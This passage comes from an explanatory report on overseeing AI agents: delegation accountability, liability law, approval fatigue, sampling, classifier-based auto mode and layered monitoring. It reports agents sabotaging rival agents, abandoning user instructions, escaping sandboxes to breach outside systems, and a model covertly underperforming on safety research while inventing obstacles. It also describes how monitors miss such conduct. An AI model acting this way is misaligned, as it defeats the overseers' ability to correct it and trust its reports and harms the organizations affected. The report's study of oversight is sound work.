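Blame is harder to divide than access. The analyst approved an investigation, the security agent delegated a mailbox search, and the sub-agent asked for a translation. Each step was reasonable, and none included emailing the employee. Tomašev and colleagues call this an accountability vacuum, and propose that every agent answer for the work of the agents it directs. Each agent would check the work of the agent below it and send a signed report upwards, so the agent at the top would mostly check whether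 the others had done their checking. The record would at least show who delegated what to whom.

They also propose "liability firebreaks", fixed points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. The first option makes sense only if a company backs the agent, because an agent has no money and no legal standing. It could work like a subcontractor's guarantee between two companies, but it changes nothing inside one company, which bears the loss anyway. The security team would therefore need the second option there.

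A long chain can work well if a computer can check each result. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove and made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. It told the lead to divide the work and the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear, but gave no other guidance on how to organize. Anthropic's first version of the proof, in September, took dozens of agents 11 days, with a researcher directing them and a platform built for the purpose.

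The hierarchy loosened as the work went on. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the lead spent its first ten minutes setting up shared tables for tasks, plans and notes, then assigned the statements to groups of 16 or 17 agents. After about 27 minutes it put off 47 statements the helpers judged too hard for the time available, and moved almost everyone to ten others. Later the helpers began creating sub-tasks and taking them without waiting for the lead. For the hardest statement, about 750 of them built a tree of 2,418 sub-tasks, up to ten levels deep.

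No person could have followed that tree as it grew, but nobody had to follow it to trust the mathematics, because a program called Lean checked every proof. A helper's mistake could waste time but couldn't end up in the final result. If agents divided a security investigation into 2,418 pieces and got 1% of them wrong, about 24 errors would go into the summaries, and no program could pick them out. Anthropic used other controls for the agents' conduct: each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, software checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. Martin calls the run a toy experiment, which is fair, because few jobs have a perfect checker and need no contact with the outside world.

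Putting one agent in charge does little by itself. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of agents built a fantasy game over 12 hours. Some groups had to organize themselves, some had fixed roles, and some had a "CEO" agent that assigned work to the others. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. Unlike a proof, a game has no test that the CEO can use to check whether its staff are doing well.

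Information can also get lost between agents. In another experiment from the same work, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, and each fact needed to choose correctly was known to only one agent. Groups of the strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. If a security team splits an investigation among several agents, one agent could have the decisive login record and the group could still reach the wrong conclusion.

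One experiment gave three agents incompatible orders. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They soon treated one another as saboteurs, locking each other's accounts, writing scripts that kept shutting down the rival versions, and disguising their own programs. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some Mythos 5 agents held a speed contest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions without asking. The same conflict could arise in a company if two managers each sent an agent to reorganize the same system. A manager above both could settle it in a few minutes, provided the agents knew whom to ask.

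### What happens when managers call an agent an employee

In July 2024 Lattice, a company that sells software for managing staff, announced that it would give AI "digital workers" official employee records. The digital workers would go through onboarding and have goals, performance measures, access to systems and a manager. Many people in human resources objected, and within days Lattice's chief executive, Sarah Franklin, said the company would not pursue the idea.

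Other companies went ahead with something similar. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers, and 23% reported that their organization lists AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. The share is probably lower across business generally, because the researchers recruited through a professional expert network and the practice was most common in large firms and in technology and financial services.

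This study by researchers at Boston University and Boston Consulting Group is the source of widespread press reports that managers check an "AI employee" less carefully. About a week after the survey, managers had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors, which were job descriptions for those in human resources and budgets for those in finance. One group read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it was a human employee called Alex. Within each field, all three groups got the same documents. The researchers analyzed results from 813 managers after excluding people who failed an attention check.

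Across the whole sample, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome. It did affect managers whose organizations already put agents on their charts. The table shows approximate results for that subgroup, from the March 2026 draft of the paper.

| Managers whose organizations list AI agents on charts | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in finding errors (F1 score) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
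| Asked for a further review that could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | 27% |

The 16% that the press reported is the fall in accuracy. Managers who were told that a human had written the drafts showed no such fall, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain it. Wiles told Human Resources Director (Dunham, 2026, *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*) that a mistake in a spreadsheet feels like your own, but "if you were to start calling your spreadsheet Steve", you might think that Steve had made it. *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (PYMNTS, 2026) mentions a participant whose colleagues blamed errors on an AI system named Kevin.

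The finding is plausible but less secure than the headlines suggest. If the subgroup was 23% of the 813 managers, it had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. In the finance version, managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People may reasonably check a new tool more closely than one with a track record. This may explain some of the gap but not all of it, because managers elsewhere read the same descriptions and didn't react this way.

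The extra requests for review may also have been reasonable. The experiment paid managers for requesting review when they had missed more than half of the errors and charged them for it when they had caught most of the errors, so managers who had checked badly were often right to ask for help. In a real company, a second reader might catch what the first one missed, but this would take another person's time. The shift in responsibility is harder to justify because a company can't discipline an AI system or make it pay compensation.

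Dunham reports that Wiles wants every agent to have a human owner who answers for what it does. That is sensible as long as the owner has real control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against placing people in a chain of delegation only to absorb the blame, which researchers call a "moral crumple zone". The security agent's owner would need the power to stop it and narrow its permissions, and enough time to read its work. An analyst who is merely named owner on top of a full workload has none of these.

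### Who is liable today

The law is already fairly clear that a company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its AI. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the reduction after the trip, and the airline then refused to pay it. The airline argued, among other things, that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, which it said treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

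The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerns a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that took an action. The reasoning still seems to apply at least as strongly to agents, because letting software act for a company is a larger step than letting it answer questions.

A similar principle has been law in California since January 2026. Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue, for example, that its agent didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

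The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless, and a court may presume a defect if the technology makes one too difficult to prove. Makers can also be liable for defects that arise later through updates or learning that they control, which matters for an agent whose memory changes its behavior.

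The directive covers individuals for injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use for work. If a security agent wiped an employee's private photos, the employee might have a claim against its maker. The employer would have no claim under the directive for its lost customer database. Nor would staff whose pay arrived late because the agent had locked the finance director's account. Compensation for those losses would depend on contracts and each country's ordinary law.

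The human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act aim to prevent harm. They require makers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and they require organizations using these systems to assign the oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The phishing agent would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act treats tools used only for cybersecurity leniently. An agent that judged employees' performance partly by how often they fall for phishing would probably count.

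Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organizations to limit an agent's access and autonomy from the start, choose the points at which a person must approve an action, and divide responsibilities clearly among managers, developers, security staff, users and outside suppliers. It is voluntary, but it states that organizations remain accountable for what their agents do.

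It is much less settled how a loss is divided among the company that uses an agent, the vendor that sells it and the developer of the underlying model. Contracts, usually written by the vendor, decide most such cases. Some courts have let claims against the vendor proceed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the maker of the screening software, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The European Commission proposed common rules in 2022 to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew them in 2025, so these claims still depend on the law of each member state.

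The standard of care is uncertain too. A company that lets an agent run for two weeks without checking on it might be careless or following normal practice, and practice is changing quickly. As more incidents become public, it will be harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent deleting a database or getting around a restriction.

Most US states have adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. That law doesn't clearly settle what happens if an AI agent exceeds its instructions, for example if the invoice agent in OpenAI's guide renewed a subscription nobody had asked it to renew. A human employee who does this can bind the company if the other side reasonably believed the employee had the authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, American legal scholars' standard summary of agency law, treats a computer program as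 a tool and not as an agent in the legal sense. But an AI agent with a name, a company mailbox and a job title looks much more like someone with authority than a web form does, so a supplier could argue that the company should honor the renewal.

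## How human oversight changes as autonomy grows

The simplest way to control an agent is to have a person approve each action before it happens. This works for the phishing agent, which rarely requests anything as serious as a quarantine, but much less well for an agent that does an analyst's whole job, because that agent acts far more often than anyone has time to check.

### Approving every action

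Suppose the security agent takes 2,000 actions a day, counting every search it runs, file it opens and message it sends. An analyst who spent 15 seconds approving each one would need 8 hours and 20 minutes, which is longer than most analysts' working day. Fifteen seconds is also too short for important decisions. Before approving a lock on the finance director's account, an analyst would want to look at the recent logins and perhaps call the director.

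The team could require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In the sample of nearly a million tool calls that Anthropic published in February 2026, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 16 of the 2,000 daily actions would need approval, which would take an analyst 80 minutes a day at five minutes each. But a person or program has to identify those 16, and an agent that wrongly classifies an action as harmless won't ask for approval.

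### How approval becomes a habit

People who approve a long series of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. The best measurements come from Claude Code, which for a long time asked users for approval before running most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone is weak evidence that they had stopped reading, because most of the commands were probably safe.

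Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request when they are asked to approve commands. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

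The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a company's staff would. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing approval with an automated check. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, although people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth request.

About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If a company requires approval for every action, its staff may therefore turn approval off.

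Users behaved differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39% of the plans. This is probably partly because people have opinions about plans and few about individual commands. The difference is still a good reason to ask people fewer, larger questions. Before the security agent investigates a stolen password, an analyst could approve which accounts and mailboxes it will examine and confirm that it won't contact the employee. The orchestrator could then hold the agent to that plan.

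### People who only watch

Once a person no longer approves each of an agent's actions, they can watch it work and intervene when something looks wrong. Experienced Claude Code users already do this to some extent, approving fewer individual actions but interrupting more often.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to supervise automated systems. Designers automate a job because they expect the machine to do it better than the operator, then ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and handling a failure usually takes more skill than normal work does. Bainbridge also noted that even a motivated person can stay attentive for only about half an hour when watching a display where almost nothing happens.

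A security analyst who has spent a year reading an AI agent's summaries could have trouble tracing an attacker through the login records when the agent makes a mistake. This is also a legal concern, because the EU's AI Act will require trained people to oversee high-risk systems, and people can lose skills they don't practice.

Bainbridge's remedy was regular practice, either by running the process by hand for part of each shift or in a simulator. A security team could give each analyst a few complete cases a week with the agent's verdict hidden. This takes up some of the time the agent saves, but it also gives the team an independent check on the agent. That check is valuable because analysts in Bono's trial missed far more phishing when shown a wrong verdict.

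### Reviewing a sample

A team can also let the agent act and check some of its decisions afterwards. For example, in October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions for the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

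The middle stage covers 400 patients. If the physicians find no errors among them, an error rate above about 0.75% would be unlikely to have produced that result. An agent with error rate p makes no errors in n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, or 0.75% for 400 cases. A single error among the 400 would raise this upper limit to about 1.2%.

The limit falls slowly as the reviewed cases add up. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to collect the evidence from an agent that handles 100 cases a month, if someone reviewed every case.

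| Reviewed cases with no error | True error rate is probably below | Time needed at 100 cases a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 1 month |
| 400 | 0.75% | 4 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 25 years |

Whether 0.75% is good enough depends on how much harm an error would do. It may be acceptable for a skin cream, but for an action that could shut down a hospital's network, a company would want stronger evidence than any realistic amount of sampling can provide.

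The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error. If physicians noticed only half of them, 400 clean cases would provide only as much evidence as 200, and the limit would double to 1.5%. If they noticed only 13.6%, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the limit would be about 5.5%. Physicians reviewing prescriptions would probably do much better, but a team that relies on sampling should occasionally plant known errors to find out how many its reviewers catch.

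Sampling is harder when errors are rare among the cases the agent closes. In the earlier example of 10,000 reported emails, the phishing agent closes 9,335 reports, 25 of which are real attacks. A random sample of 400 closed reports would contain about one of these attacks on average, and none about a third of the time, so an agent that misses 5% of all attacks could easily produce a clean sample. Reviewing the 400 reports could also take analysts up to 200 hours, at Microsoft's upper estimate of 30 minutes each. They would probably find more missed attacks by concentrating on reports the agent only just decided to close, while still drawing some at random to estimate the overall rate.

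In both jobs, the system makes one kind of decision repeatedly, so earlier cases help predict later ones. A junior security analyst handles many kinds of task. If the 400 reviewed cases were spread evenly over 20 kinds, each would have only 20 cases, and no errors in 20 cases is consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%. The tasks that matter most, such as responding when an attacker has taken over an executive's account, might come up twice a year. An average over all the tasks would mostly reflect the easy and frequent ones.

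The agent's model and memory may also change during the four months it takes to collect 400 cases. If they do, the old record still gives some evidence of how the changed agent will perform, but the calculation no longer holds.

Testing the agent in advance can also miss problems that arise in unfamiliar situations. After its long-running model misbehaved in ways that no test had covered, OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which testers actively look for failures.

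### Automated reviewers

If people can't check every action and checking a sample isn't enough, a company can have another model do the checking. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, does this. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, low-risk steps, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, run without a check. Before anything riskier runs, a second model, called a classifier, compares the action with what the user asked for and decides whether to allow it.

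The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions planted there don't reach it directly. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

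In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. Of the dangerous commands it allowed, testers stopped only 6 and missed 110. Having people also check every command would therefore have added almost no protection, at least when they were approving by habit.

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real overreach is often less obvious. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, taken from its own staff's sessions. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For instance, one user had asked the agent to clean up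 a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier work.

A model reviewing a security agent's actions would have the same trouble. An analyst who writes "deal with this phishing campaign" probably wants the agent to remove the fraudulent messages. The analyst may also want it to block the supplier whose hacked account sent them, but the reviewing model would have to infer that from a few words.

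False alarms are less of a problem. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real ones. At that rate, it would block about 8 of the security agent's 2,000 actions a day. The agent can usually find another way to do the task, so most of these blocks wouldn't interrupt anyone.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting live data, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

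The results on prompt injection look even better. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. By the 3/n rule, the success rate would be below about 0.4%. But the attempts were 72 scenarios tried ten times each, and a tester learns less from repeating a scenario than from trying a new one. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, and attacks tuned against the current one might do better.

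Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic partly agrees, since it still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

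### Judging the whole sequence

A reviewer that considers each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several. Suppose the security agent opens the finance director's mailbox for one investigation, copies three messages into its notes, and later attaches the notes to a support ticket that an outside contractor can read. An analyst might well approve each step, but would not approve giving the contractor access to the director's mail.

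In July 2026, OpenAI described a trajectory monitor it had built for its long-running model. The monitor follows the session as it develops and checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the record and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. People then have to make a decision only when the monitor alerts them.

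When OpenAI replayed some of the model's past misbehavior, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, but this is limited evidence. OpenAI gives no detection rate. The model didn't necessarily repeat its original misbehavior in the replay, because its output varies between runs and OpenAI couldn't recreate the conditions perfectly. OpenAI also already knew about these cases, so the test can't show how well the monitor would recognize a new kind of failure. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often.

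By the autumn the company had a more elaborate system for its own research and staff use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers, in which the checks that use fewer resources come first.

| Layer | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Activation probes | Scan the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. They raise many false alarms so as to miss as little as possible |
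| Reviewing model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, visible reasoning and use of tools |
| Investigating agent | Reads the agent's full history and can run code in isolation to check the evidence |
| Automated investigation | For sensitive work, compares the history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person |

People see only the cases that these automated checks pass on. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes didn't flag to the reviewing model. This is the same precaution as rechecking some of the phishing agent's closed reports, and it lets OpenAI estimate what the probes miss. The most sensitive activity, including the training of the most advanced models, goes straight to the reviewing model.

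OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such close monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A security team might find that this costs little compared with an analyst's time, but it might be too expensive for a business running thousands of simple agents.

Monitoring also affects how developers can train a model. If they penalize a model whenever its visible reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the system, OpenAI saw this in earlier research, so it doesn't change the model's reward when a monitor catches misconduct in training. This keeps the monitors more useful, but their findings don't directly correct the model.

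In November 2026 OpenAI described how it combines monitoring with other safeguards, so that if one fails, another can still prevent or limit the harm. The balance changes as a model gets more access. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff or customers use the model for practical work, OpenAI has to loosen the isolation and rely more on the model's own behavior and on controls in the product. The model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

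A security team could copy this sequence on a small scale. It could first run its agent on recorded cases with no live access, then let it read live data while analysts carry out its suggestions, and then let it lock ordinary accounts itself under a monitor. This loosens oversight in steps, as Utah's pilot does, but here each step also changes which safeguard the team mainly relies on. The team therefore needs to test the next safeguard before it relaxes the current one.

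### How long it takes to stop an agent

A monitor only helps if someone can act on its warning in time. Under its August policy, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

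On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post when it got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported that the monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes later and that a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the run stopped only after about two and a half hours, because the automatic shutdown failed. An agent that takes 2,000 actions over 24 hours would take about 21 in 15 minutes and about 208 in two and a half hours.

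Mediafax also reports that OpenAI's later review found similar cases, some of which the monitoring system had rated as less serious than they were. When an agent failed to find the information it was looking for, the system sometimes treated this as a sign that the agent hadn't got out, even though it had already contacted outside services. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent this kind of access.

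In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job has an ID, which the system checks whenever the job requests output from a model. When a person or an automated system orders a job to stop, the job stops receiving model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose access to their models. Control Room removes most of the delay that occurred in September after the decision to stop. It doesn't shorten the time needed to decide, and it can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

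A security team that uses an agent to handle phishing reports should decide in advance what the agent does if its monitor fails. If the agent keeps closing reports unmonitored, an attack could go unnoticed. If it stops, reports pile up for the analysts. Stopping is usually better for this job, because the team can see the backlog and work through it in the morning.

People are slowest to make decisions at night. Diario TI reports that in late October false alarms still kept OpenAI from using round-the-clock alerts everywhere. Only alerts about the training of its most advanced models could wake a staff member at any hour, and most others waited for working hours. A smaller company would struggle more. If every harmless action that auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked sent an alert, an agent taking 2,000 actions over 24 hours would wake someone two or three times in an eight-hour night.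 People who get that many false alarms soon stop paying close attention to them, as Claude Code's users did with permission requests. OpenAI was working on a safeguard that automatically pauses activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. For an agent that works overnight, an automatic pause is probably safer than a tired person's judgment, if pausing does little harm.

OpenAI also ran its newer monitors on the recorded activity from July's Hugging Face breach. In this replay, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, according to Business Today. That was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which would have given staff ample time to intervene. But OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it had already studied in detail, and the original breach began in tests where these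 monitors weren't running.

Gaps in monitoring can delay the discovery of a breach by weeks. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health portal. It opened public files and some private ones, but the Australian authorities said it had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later, on 11 August, when it reviewed its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. According to Mediafax, OpenAI has since notified dozens of other organizations about agents that got around security controls or affected their systems in other unwanted ways, and the review will take months. No stopping mechanism could have helped in June, because nobody knew about the breach. Records of the agent's actions still made it possible to find the breach later and warn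 the people affected.

A company that buys an agent shouldn't assume that the agent's developer will respond to alerts. OpenAI uses a version of its monitoring on some outside use of its most capable models. According to Diario TI, this version can pause a conversation and send alerts to business customers, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's own reviewers. The customer's security team would have to understand the alert and act on it.

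### Work that is hard to judge

Monitors look for things an agent shouldn't do, and are much less likely to notice when it does a job badly. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model that runs its Dots, underperformed on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

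OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The lower score on safety research was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI acknowledges that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

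OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behavior. A reviewer who sees one weak result can't easily tell whether the agent held back or the task was hard, and GPT-6 Astra failed most of the items under both descriptions. OpenAI could see the gap only by comparing results under the two descriptions. A company making the same comparison would need roughly 490 graded items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 10% and 16%. In practice it would need more, because items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Few companies have that many comparable pieces of work with known answers.

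Suppose a manager asks the security agent to find out which employee has been talking to a journalist. An agent with doubts about the request could search the mail logs half-heartedly and report that it found nothing. A human analyst might do the same, but would probably also complain to a colleague or ask for a different assignment, which would alert the team. The agent's report would look the same as an honest report of finding nothing.

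The team can still make the behavior easier to catch by occasionally including a case with a known answer among the real ones and checking whether the agent finds it. It could also tell the agent that it may refuse a task or raise a concern, since a refusal does the team very little harm compared with a false "nothing found". But known cases only work for tasks where the team can construct an answer, and they test how the agent investigates much better than how it decides which investigations to start.

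The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee, and that no other method can yet fully replace reading their visible reasoning. A team that gives its agent more freedom because last year's monitors worked well should test those monitors again whenever it changes the model.
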